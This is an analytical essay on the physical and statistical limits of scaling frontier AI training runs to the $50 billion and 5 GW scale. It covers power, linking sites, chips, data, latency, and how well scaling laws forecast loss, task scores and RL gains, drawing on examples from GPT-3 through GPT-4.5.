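The power record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, it would reach about 4 GW of IT power, or 5 GW in total, around mid-2028. But the sites under construction are behind this trend, with only about 2.3 GW due by then. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest projects go from empty land to operation in a little under two years. A 5 GW campus not yet under construction is therefore unlikely to open before late 2028, and 2029 seems more realistic if it also needs new power plants.

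### Linking several sites

A developer that can't get 5 GW at one site could spread the run over several. OpenAI is due to use both Fairwater Wisconsin and the Stargate site in New Mexico, which Epoch AI projects will have 1.75 GW of IT power in 2028. Together they would have about 4 GW of IT power, or roughly 5 GW of total power. If OpenAI could use all of both sites for one run, it would reach 5 GW in 2028 with only what is already under construction.

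The difficulty is keeping the copies of the model identical. In each training step, the chips process one batch of text and calculate a gradient, the correction to make to each parameter. The sites must combine their gradients before starting the next step. Nesov estimated the network this requires by scaling up from Llama 3.1, which took about six seconds per step and had 1.6 terabytes of gradients (4 bytes for each of 405 billion parameters).

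He considered a system of 500,000 Blackwells, with 80 times Llama's computing power. Since the best model size grows with the square root of compute, its model would be about nine times larger, with 15 terabytes of gradients. Llama's chips worked in tightly connected groups of eight, and a Blackwell rack connects 72 faster chips, with 22 times the computing power of Llama's groups. Steps could therefore be about 2.5 times faster despite the larger model. Nesov thought it reasonable to allow one second of Llama's six for communication, which becomes 0.4 seconds here:

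15 terabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 0.4 seconds = 300 terabits per second (Tbps)

He considered this practical even for undersea cables. Training for longer doesn't require more bandwidth, because a run four times as long would use a model twice as large, but each step would also take twice as long. Epoch AI was similarly optimistic, expecting links between data centres to reach 4,000 to 20,000 Tbps, enough for runs of 3 × 10^29 FLOP or more.

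Nesov's calculation is for a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. Many recent models are sparse and use only a small share of their parameters on each token, but the sites still have to exchange gradients for all of them. A model with 32 times as many parameters in total as it uses on each token could need up to 32 times the traffic, or nearly 10,000 Tbps instead of 300 Tbps. That is still within Epoch AI's range.

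Google has the most experience training across several data centres. Epoch AI thought in 2024 that it had probably trained Gemini Ultra this way. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes clusters of Google campuses around Omaha and Columbus, and cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the Columbus sites exceed 1 GW, about half of it for AI. But campuses within one region are easier to connect than sites in Wisconsin and New Mexico, and no developer is known to have trained a frontier model over that kind of distance.

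If linking works, a company's total capacity limits the size of its largest run. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that US data centres would have 30 GW for AI by 2030, and that the largest company would hold a third of it and might put 80% of its share, or 8 GW, into one run. The build-out has since outgrown that estimate. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI*, an October newsletter, that Anthropic alone would go from 5 GW in 2026 to over 15 GW in 2028. Van Nieuwerburgh expects US developers to complete 183 GW of capacity by 2032.

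### Chips and memory

The world already makes enough chips for a $50 billion system, which at Nesov's rack price would be equivalent to 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shipments of Google's TPUs alone came to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, double the quarter before. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the sites Epoch AI tracks held about 12 million H100-equivalents in July, or 27% of the world's AI compute. That implies a world total of around 44 million, so a $50 billion system would take 5% of it.

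The 5 GW system would need far more, at 15 million H100-equivalents, or a third of all the computing power installed in July 2026. No buyer could collect that many today, but the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the installed total grows at the same rate, it will reach about 275 million H100-equivalents by mid-2028, and the 5 GW system will again need only about 5% of it. By the start of 2030, the total would be around 1.1 billion. A tenth of that is close to the 100 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI had expected one training run to be able to use, so its chip forecast looks about right.

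However, it depends on growth continuing, and a reader of *Slowdown After 2028* argued that part of the recent growth can happen only once. He estimated that AI used only 5% to 10% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, so AI companies could expand quickly by taking over existing capacity. Once they have it, chip supply can grow only as fast as companies build factories. Another reader expected factory capacity to become a problem around 2028, when the 5 GW systems would need their chips.

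Memory could become a problem sooner. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor so that it can read the model's parameters quickly. In 2024, Epoch AI named this memory and the packaging that joins it to the processor as two bottlenecks in chip production. It thought manufacturers' planned expansion would probably be enough for the chips in its forecast, but memory was in short supply in 2026.

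A processor can't train a large model without memory beside it, so a shortage of either limits the number of finished chips. If memory makers expand more slowly than planned, growth in chip supply could slow before 2028, even if TSMC has processors to sell.

In China, chips have been a tighter limit than power. 30 GW of data centres would use power equal to 2.5% of China's average electricity load, compared with 5% of America's and 90% of Britain's (Epoch AI, 2025). Yet Huawei's Horinger site, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. It had 150 MW of IT power in February 2026, or 16% of Colossus 2's current total, so it gets less than half as much computing per watt. In July, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reported that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a 1 GW site with only domestic chips and had switched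 on part of it. If its chips are no more efficient than Huawei's, a full gigawatt there would train a much smaller model than a gigawatt at Colossus 2.

### Training data

More compute helps pretraining only if there is enough text to go with it. For a given amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more, and somewhere between the two is the combination with the lowest loss. Researchers describe it as a number of tokens per parameter. The best-known measurement, from DeepMind's Chinchilla project, was about 20 at 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta measured 40 for Llama 3.1 at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and Nesov's extrapolation of Meta's results reaches about 60 at 5 × 10^28. (Meta's experiments used no more than 10^22 FLOP each, so the extrapolation is a long one.)

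Developers like sparse models, also known as mixtures of experts, because they give better results for the same compute, but they need more training tokens per active parameter than dense models. Nesov cites a January 2025 study which found that a model using an eighth of its parameters for each token needs about three times as many, and one using a thirty-second needs about six times as many. Starting from Llama's 40 tokens per parameter, that gives 120 and 240.

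Since compute is 6 × N × D and the best D is a fixed ratio r times N, the text needed is

D = √(r × compute ÷ 6)

For the active parameters of a sparse model, the results are:

| Run | Dense (r = 40) | One-eighth active (r = 120) | One-thirty-second active (r = 240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW level, 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 160 trillion tokens | 280 trillion | 400 trillion |
| $50 billion system, 8 × 10^27 | 230 trillion | 400 trillion | 570 trillion |
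| 5 GW level, 5 × 10^28 | 580 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

Developers don't have this much good text. The largest datasets with a published size were those for Alibaba's Qwen 3, with 36 trillion tokens, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, with 40 trillion. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, held about 240 trillion tokens before 2023, but much of that text is too poor to use. Nesov guessed that at least 50 trillion of those tokens were of some value.

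Developers can also train on the same text more than once. In 2023 experiments that Nesov relies on, repeating a dataset about five times worked nearly as well as having five times as much fresh text, and up to about 15 repetitions still helped somewhat. Fifty trillion tokens repeated five times make 250 trillion, just enough for a dense model on a $50 billion system. The sparsest model would need 11 or 12 repetitions. At the 5 GW level, it would need 14 repetitions of a 100-trillion-token dataset, which is more than twice as large as any published one.

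Those experiments used datasets of less than a trillion tokens. One of Nesov's readers objected that a dataset of tens of trillions of tokens already explains the same facts in many different words, so repeating it might help less than the experiments suggest. Nesov replied that repeating good text can still work better than adding bad text, since in the same experiments, training twice on the better half of a dataset worked better than training once on all of it. Nobody has published an experiment showing how well repetition works with 50 trillion tokens, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

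Epoch AI's data forecast looks too generous for sparse models. At the low end, Epoch expected 400 trillion usable tokens by 2030, after allowing for repetition and for images, video and audio, enough for a run of 6 × 10^28 FLOP. At 240 tokens per parameter, the same data supports a run of only 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

Developers have several ways around the shortage. They can train a denser model, which needs less text but gets less out of each FLOP. They can also train on video or on text written by other models, or spend more of the compute on RL, which trains the model on its own attempts. Spending half of the run's compute on RL reduces the text needed for pretraining by about 30%. All of these change what the extra compute achieves, so a run that relies on them is less certain to succeed than a larger version of a run that has already worked.

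### Delays inside a run

Some of the work in training can't happen in parallel. The chips have to finish one step before starting the next, and within a step they have to work through the model's layers in order. Llama 3.1 processed about 17 million tokens per step, so its 16 trillion tokens took about a million steps. At six seconds each, those steps would take nearly 70 days, close to the 72 that the run lasted.

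With the same batch size, 230 trillion tokens would take 14 million steps. To finish in 3.5 months, a $50 billion system would have to complete each step in about two thirds of a second. The main obstacle is that each chip gets a smaller piece of the work and spends more of its time moving data. The distance between sites matters less, because a signal in optical fibre covers 2,000 kilometres in about a hundredth of a second.

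Developers can train in fewer steps by using larger batches, but past a certain size each extra token in the batch improves the model less. Epoch AI's *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) found that data movement would start to limit runs at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, and that a "latency wall" would make runs above 2 × 10^31 FLOP impossible. The lower figure is more cautious than the 2030 forecast, published a few months earlier, which put the limit from delays at 3 × 10^30 FLOP or higher.

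A run on a $50 billion system stays below the scale at which data movement becomes a problem, but a 5 GW run exceeds it by a factor of 2.5. Epoch AI thought that much larger batches might overcome this limit. Newer hardware should also help, because larger groups of tightly connected chips can share each piece of the work.

### Which limit binds first

Training text is the first limit on a $50 billion system. The power and chips are available, and the largest sites of late 2026 are already near that size by cost. Fitting a system as fast as 909,000 Blackwells on one site will take longer. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million H100-equivalents there in late 2028. If that figure counts 8-bit operations on Rubin chips, it equals about 2.3 million H100s for 16-bit training, almost exactly the size of the system. A developer that used the whole system for one pretraining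 run would have to repeat its text five times for a dense model and more for a sparse one. Repetition wouldn't stop the run, but the gain would be smaller than the scaling laws for fresh text predict.

At 5 GW, power at a single site is the first limit on a training run. Text is even scarcer at that scale, but a developer can work around poor data with some loss of efficiency, while it can't run chips without electricity. No campus under construction will have 5 GW by 2028, so a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP that year would have to link sites, and its developer would also face the data-movement problem. Epoch AI's researchers extrapolated the growth of AI supercomputers to June 2030 and reached a similar view. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* quotes their projection of a system that has 2 million chips, costs $200 billion and needs 9 GW. They thought the industry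 could probably supply the chips and the money, but that no existing industrial site could match 9 GW in one place.

A training run that itself costs $50 billion needs a system costing about $0.8 trillion. That would buy 20 GW of capacity at Van Nieuwerburgh's price per gigawatt, or about 30 GW if the system used Blackwell chips. The system's chips would equal about 85% of all the AI compute installed in July 2026. No amount of money could make such a run possible in the next two years. It may be physically possible by 2030 if chip and memory production grows fast enough and developers learn to train across many sites.

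## Predicting a large model from small ones

A developer can't test a $50 billion model before paying to train it, so it relies on scaling laws fitted to much smaller runs. These laws predict pretraining loss well, but they are less reliable for scores on particular tasks and barely predict revenue.

### How a scaling law is made

The best-known recipe comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the DeepMind study that produced the Chinchilla model. They trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. One of their methods has five steps:

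1. Fix a compute budget, such as 6 × 10^18 FLOP.
2. Train models of several sizes on that budget. The smallest have too few parameters to do well and the largest see too little text, so a plot of loss against model size forms a valley.
3. Fit a parabola to the valley. The size at the bottom is the best one for that budget.
4. Repeat with larger budgets. DeepMind used nine, up to 3 × 10^21 FLOP.
5. Draw a curve through the best sizes and extend it to the budget of the large run. The curve gives the number of parameters, N, and dividing the budget by 6N gives the number of tokens, D.

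Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a single formula to all their runs, which predicts the loss itself:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the pretraining loss. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can know exactly which word a writer will choose next. A/N^a is the extra loss from a finite model, and B/D^b is the extra loss from finite text. These two terms make up the reducible loss, the only part that more compute can lower.

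The other five letters are constants that the researchers adjust until the formula matches the runs. Two versions are in circulation:

| Fit | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2022) | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Corrected (2024) | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues published the correction in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They didn't have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a published chart, reading each run's model size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the colour. The original constants fitted these runs noticeably worse than new ones did. The original constants also implied that a model of Chinchilla's size needs about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind's two other methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The DeepMind researchers confirmed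 that the error came from a setting that made their fitting software stop before it found the best constants.

### What more compute buys

If a developer always chooses the best N and D for its budget, the formula implies that reducible loss shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power −ab/(a + b). With the corrected constants, that power is −0.178. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.178, or 0.66, a cut of 34%. A 250-fold increase multiplies it by 0.37, a cut of 63%. (The original constants give cuts of 30% and 57%.)

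The table applies the corrected formula to a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the size of Llama 3.1's training run, and then to runs 10 and 250 times larger. The largest requires slightly more compute than a $50 billion system could deliver in 3.5 months.

| Training compute | Best N | Best D | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 640 billion | 10 trillion | 0.074 | 1.891 |
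| 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.1 trillion | 32 trillion | 0.049 | 1.866 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 11 trillion | 155 trillion | 0.028 | 1.845 |

The 63% cut in reducible loss lowers total loss by only 2.4%, because reducible loss is already a small part of the total. The loss is an average of logarithms, so it can be converted back into a typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token, which rises from 15.1% to 15.8%.

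The formula alone isn't enough to put a price on that gain. The average counts every token equally, but a customer who wants a working program cares most about the few tokens that decide whether it works. A drop of 0.046 could come from slightly better guesses everywhere or from solving problems that the smaller model couldn't. The numbers also aren't comparable between developers, because they depend on the text and on how each developer divides it into tokens.

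The example is also sensitive to the constants. At 10^21 FLOP, within the range of DeepMind's runs, the original and corrected versions predict losses within about 0.01 of each other, so a researcher could hardly tell them apart. At 10^28 FLOP they differ by 0.10, more than twice the improvement that the corrected formula predicts from the 250-fold increase. The original constants also put the best D at about 480 trillion tokens instead of 155 trillion, which would lead to a very different plan for the large run.

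Leaving out the irreducible loss makes an even bigger difference. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the published exponents and reports that nearly all studies that fit a curve without it find that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. On that curve, 250 times the compute lowers the total loss by 24%, ten times the reduction in the table. Loss can't follow that curve forever, because text is never fully predictable, but small runs are too far from the irreducible loss to show clearly what it is.

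### Predictions that developers have checked

The −0.05 figure comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI study that produced the early measurements Amodei recalled. Its models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell smoothly as compute grew by a factor of more than a million, and the shape of the network hardly affected it.

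Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had good curves but drew bad advice from them, which was to spend extra compute mostly on larger models. With ten times the compute, they recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed a similar approach for two years, and GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the error to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the adjustments to the parameters shrink during training. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made training on less text look worse than it was. Most of their models were also very small.

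DeepMind tested its own advice by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, its previous large model. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It did better on a wide range of tasks and scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. By the corrected formula, a model with the right balance of parameters and training data could have matched Gopher's loss with half the compute. A mistaken scaling law can therefore be very expensive, even if it fits the small runs well.

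OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve with an irreducible term to models that used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. By Nesov's estimate for GPT-4, each of these smaller runs used no more than about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the large run began, without looking at its partial results, and measured loss on internal code it had kept out of the training data. The final loss was almost exactly what the curve predicted. The report shows this in a chart but gives no numerical error, and a company has more reason to publish a successful forecast than a failed one. Still, the result shows that a careful developer can predict loss across a 10,000-fold gap in compute.

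Meta used this method to choose a design. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, found the model size with the lowest loss at each budget, and extrapolated the trend to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The result was a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta built one with 405 billion parameters.

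A tiny difference in the exponent changes the prediction a lot over a gap that wide. The report gives the best number of tokens as 0.29 × C^0.53, which is about 10.5 trillion for this budget, but an exponent of about 0.538 would give 16.55 trillion. Meta also found that the valleys become flatter at larger budgets, so a model somewhat larger or smaller than the best size performs nearly as well.

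### From loss to task scores

Developers have also tried to forecast how well a model will complete tasks, which is what customers pay for. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models trained with at most 1/1,000 of its compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. OpenAI needed small models that sometimes solved a problem to forecast its pass rate, because very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to measure.

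Trends can also reverse. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, OpenAI's earlier models did worse as they grew, but GPT-4 did much better. Extending the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

Meta made its forecast in two steps. It first predicted the loss on the correct answers to a benchmark, then used an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into a score. The curve is S-shaped because a weak model's score stays near the level of guessing until its loss falls far enough, and a strong model's score can't rise above 100%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast was only slightly too low. Meta fitted the first step to its small runs but added its older Llama 2 models when fitting the second, so part of the curve was based on models much larger than the small ones.

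*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested the two-step method on more tasks. The "ladder" was 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on four amounts of text. The targets were two models from the open OLMo 2 family, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The ladder models had the same design and data mix as the targets, and training all 16 took less than 1% of the targets' combined compute.

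For both targets, the two-step method predicted scores to within two points on four of the eight tasks, and its average error over all eight was about four points. Predicting scores directly from N and D, without first predicting the loss, gave average errors of more than 30 points. The two-step method still missed the ARC-Challenge scores by about 17%. Meta had predicted the same benchmark well with much the same method, so success in one project doesn't guarantee success in another.

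*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly as loss fell. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, got worse with scale, or showed too much noise or too little trend to extrapolate.

The pattern also varied between experiments. One research group's results on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, rose and fell, while another group's followed a clean curve. In one comparison of two training datasets, which one looked better depended on the text used to measure the loss. As Lourie and colleagues acknowledged, these results reflect the methods of the time. Better techniques might make more tasks predictable.

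*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces a fixed formula with a neural network trained on the training histories of open models. The network predicts a model's later scores from its scores so far and its losses on individual tokens. The average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, and the method also worked on model families that were not in its training data.

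This is a real improvement, but the tasks that would justify a $50 billion system are much harder than most tasks in the forecasting literature. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that earlier methods had not been tried on graduate-level science or olympiad programming. Post-training also adds uncertainty. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which models trained with similar compute had very different abilities because post-training brought out more of what some of them could do.

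### Predicting reinforcement learning

RL needs its own forecasts, since it takes a growing share of compute and doesn't aim to lower pretraining loss. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on the problem, mostly at Meta. They trained models on mathematics problems, kept 1,000 problems aside and measured the pass rate, the share of attempts at those problems that succeeded. They found that it followed an S-shaped curve:

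pass rate = S + (M − S) ÷ (1 + (H ÷ C)^k)

S is the pass rate before RL, M is the ceiling it approaches, C is the RL compute so far, H is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. For their best method, k was about 2, so the model has made about 90% of the possible gain when C is three times H.

The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For a larger sparse model, a fit to 16,000 chip-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. When they repeated a run three times, the estimated ceiling of roughly 0.61 varied by about 0.02.

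These curves can prevent an expensive mistake. Small batches and short answers gave faster progress at first but lower ceilings, so a developer that picked the best score from a brief test would often choose the wrong method. Comparing the fitted ceilings identified the right one.

Numerical precision could matter just as much. The software that generated the model's attempts and the software that trained on them calculated slightly different probabilities for the same token. In an early version of the method, using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A developer that moves to new chips or a new number format could create a similar mismatch, and a curve fitted before the change would not show its effect.

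However, the test extrapolated only a short distance. If a $50 billion system spent half of a 3.5-month run on RL, that would take about 1.2 billion chip-hours, nearly 12,000 times as many as the longest run in the study. A developer couldn't usefully put that much compute into one small model and one set of problems, because the model would reach its ceiling long before then. The developer would need a larger model and many new tasks, and each would have a different curve. Khatri and colleagues list scaling laws that cover model size, pretraining compute and RL data as future work.

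Newer results suggest that the shape of the curve is itself uncertain. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a line that rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. Both were used to predict results at up to about twice the fitted compute, and which predicted better depended on the training data and the task. The two can look almost identical over one doubling, but over a factor of 12,000 the line keeps rising while the S-shaped curve flattens, so the choice between them would decide whether the extra compute looked worthwhile.

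Cheng and colleagues also tested whether training on mathematics helped with other tasks, by training Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model got better while the other got worse. On mathematics, the trained model was more likely than the original to solve a problem on its first attempt, but when both had 1,024 attempts at each problem, the trained model often solved fewer of them. A forecast of the pass rate on the training problems is therefore a poor guide to how well the model will do a customer's work in another field.

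Choosing a different measure can make RL more predictable. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, a 2026 Google DeepMind study, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues trained small agents to play two computer games. Game scores extrapolated badly because the points available don't increase steadily with skill. The researchers then ranked the agents by Elo, the chess rating system, counting a win whenever one agent outscored another in the same game world. Elo rose by about 240 points in one game and 224 in the other for each tenfold increase in compute, so an agent with ten times the compute should win nearly 80% of the time. The trend predicted results at 10 times the compute used to fit it, and a run at about 100 times was also close to the trend.

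These were small game-playing networks, so the result may not carry over to language models. An Elo rating also shows which agent is better, but not how much more useful it is. In one of the games, the best model size fell at some budgets before rising again. Zheng and colleagues concluded that researchers shouldn't expect every RL environment to have a scaling law.

### Reaching the scale of a $50 billion system

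A developer that stopped its small runs at 10^22 FLOP, as Meta did, would have to extrapolate about 800,000-fold to predict a 3.5-month run on a $50 billion system, and 5 million-fold to predict the 5 GW run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Both are far beyond the longest extrapolation that a developer has publicly shown to work, which was the 10,000-fold prediction for GPT-4.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. The laws worked only after the researchers carefully tuned settings such as the learning rate. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, no law was visible. With 64 the law appeared, and with 256 it was accurate. Many small runs that seem to contradict a scaling law may have poor settings.

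Tuning didn't make distant predictions reliable. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to several independent samples of runs. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, mainly because each sample gave a different estimate of the irreducible loss.

That uncertainty affected a design choice in their study, which compared two places to put a component that keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range. One design was better at every size tested. The other would eventually overtake it if each design had its own irreducible loss, but not if both had the same one, and the small runs couldn't settle which assumption was right. *Skaling* (2026) reports a similar problem with the formula itself. Hoffmann's formula fitted one set of runs almost perfectly, but its error was about three times as large on the runs farthest from the fitted range as on runs within it.

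Developers could shorten the extrapolation by training models at sizes in between. A 3.5-month run on a $50 billion system costs about $3 billion, so at the same price per FLOP, runs a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth as large would cost about $3 million, $30 million and $300 million. Together they would add 11% to the cost and reduce the final extrapolation from 800,000-fold to tenfold. The largest of the three would be close to the estimated size of GPT-6 Astra. Larger models are also easier to tune. In the 2026 experiments, the share of settings that came close to the best result rose from 8% at 4 million parameters to 28% at 134 million.

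This reply largely answers the objection about distance, but it works only if the small runs are built and trained the same way as the large one. They aren't if a developer trains its small models on fresh text but has to repeat text in the large run, moves from a dense model to a sparse one, or switches to a less precise number format. The developer can build some of these changes into the small runs, for example by limiting their text so that they repeat it as often as the large run will.

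Changes in training data make prediction harder. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have roughly the same abilities, whatever their size or design, as long as they train on the same data. A developer that adds video or model-written text to have enough data for a larger run can no longer assume that the same drop in loss will bring the same improvement in abilities as before.

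Small runs work well for choosing settings and finding many faults, but some methods fail only after longer training. Khatri and colleagues limited their first comparisons to about 4,000 chip-hours because some of the options became unstable beyond that, and a short test would have missed those failures. A run a tenth the size of the final one would probably catch most such problems, at a tenth of the cost.

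### New abilities and prices

Forecasts are least reliable for new abilities, because the methods extrapolate from early signs of success, and a task that every small model fails provides none. OpenAI had to exclude the hardest HumanEval problems from its forecast for GPT-4. Forecasts of new abilities are also the most valuable, because a developer needs those abilities to justify a much larger run when customers can already buy the existing ones from models that cost far less to train.

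A small error in a forecast score can also mean a large error in the model's estimated value. Suppose an agent has to complete 20 steps in a row and can't recover from a mistake. If it succeeds at each step 98% of the time, as forecast, it finishes 67% of its jobs. If the forecast is four points too high, which is about the average error in the ladder study, the true rate is 94% and the agent finishes only 29%. An employer might pay well for the first agent and nothing for the second. Agents that can check and repair their own work would be less sensitive to the success rate at each step, but the developer would then have to forecast how well they do that.

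Prices also depend on things outside the model, including what rivals charge and how much each answer costs to produce. OpenAI could not have learned from experiments on small models what buyers would pay for GPT-4.5, for example. An intermediate run can provide some evidence of what buyers will pay, because a model trained with a tenth of the compute may be good enough to sell.

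## How results at one scale have decided the next

In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that solved 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and about 70% of those in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source software. In *what o3 becomes by 2028*, Nesov argued that o3 came too late to affect the training systems of about 1 GW that companies were already building. But nobody had yet committed to the next level, a 5 GW system that would cost $100 billion to $200 billion. The largest cloud companies each spent $30 billion to $50 billion a year on all capital projects, and Nesov thought they would want a stronger case before putting several years of that spending into one system.

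He expected that case to depend on o3's successors, which developers would train on the 1 GW systems with about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, 250 times the compute of GPT-4. The results would be visible by late 2026. He thought scaling could slow before 2028 only if those models disappointed. In his view, they could loosen the limit on funding without transforming the economy, even if they remained "a successful normal technology".

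The successor models used less training compute than Nesov expected, and some decisions about the next scale were made before their release. OpenAI trained Astra, which it released in September 2026, with an estimated total of almost 10^27 FLOP, a fifth of what he expected, and no known run has used a whole 1 GW site. Astra still scores 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI had already agreed to lease its 10 GW campus by August, although it may have seen early results from Astra by then.

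### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI's decision to train GPT-4 looks the most straightforward. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and training GPT-4 took about 60 times as much. OpenAI already had a scaling law that had held over a million-fold range of compute, and it used small models to predict GPT-4's final loss. It had no comparable way to predict how much a lower loss would be worth.

The size of the improvement became public only in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss since GPT-3.5 (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). He acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. OpenAI measured the loss, also called log-perplexity, on code from its own codebase that the models had not seen in training.

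GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This means the typical probability they gave the correct token rose from 37% to 40%. Nobody could have predicted GPT-4's abilities from that difference. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, said more generally that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

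GPT-4's commercial result was clearer. The model cost more than $100 million to train, and OpenAI's annualised revenue reached $2 billion in the year it came out. GPT-3.5 earned part of that revenue, but OpenAI could plainly afford a successor costing several times as much.

### GPT-4.5 and the turn to reinforcement learning

OpenAI tried the same approach again with GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. By outside estimates, the model took about 20 times the compute of GPT-4 and the run cost around $400 million. The loss improved, but OpenAI now had a different kind of model to compare it with. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post on pretraining loss, lists approximate losses for four OpenAI models beside their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI capability index:

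| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o and had a clearly lower loss. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with practically the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to RL. When GPT-4.5 came out, customers could already use o1, which scored higher, and OpenAI had announced o3. OpenAI later discontinued GPT-4.5.

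Anthropic's models also improved in ability without a similar improvement in loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their index scores were 130, 133 and 140.

It would have been a mistake to conclude from GPT-4.5 that larger pretraining runs were no longer worth paying for. GPT-4.5 was better pretrained than the model it was compared with, but only the other model had RL training for reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.5, a later reasoning model, had about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4.5. This suggests that GPT-4.5's main weakness was the missing RL, and that its pretraining was good enough for a later flagship.

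For a time, though, OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from RL and other post-training. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2's pretraining was hardly better than that of GPT-4, a model nearly three years older. According to gw (2026), in the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, it was basically common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. If so, the company turned to RL partly because its pretraining runs hadn't worked, as well as because RL had.

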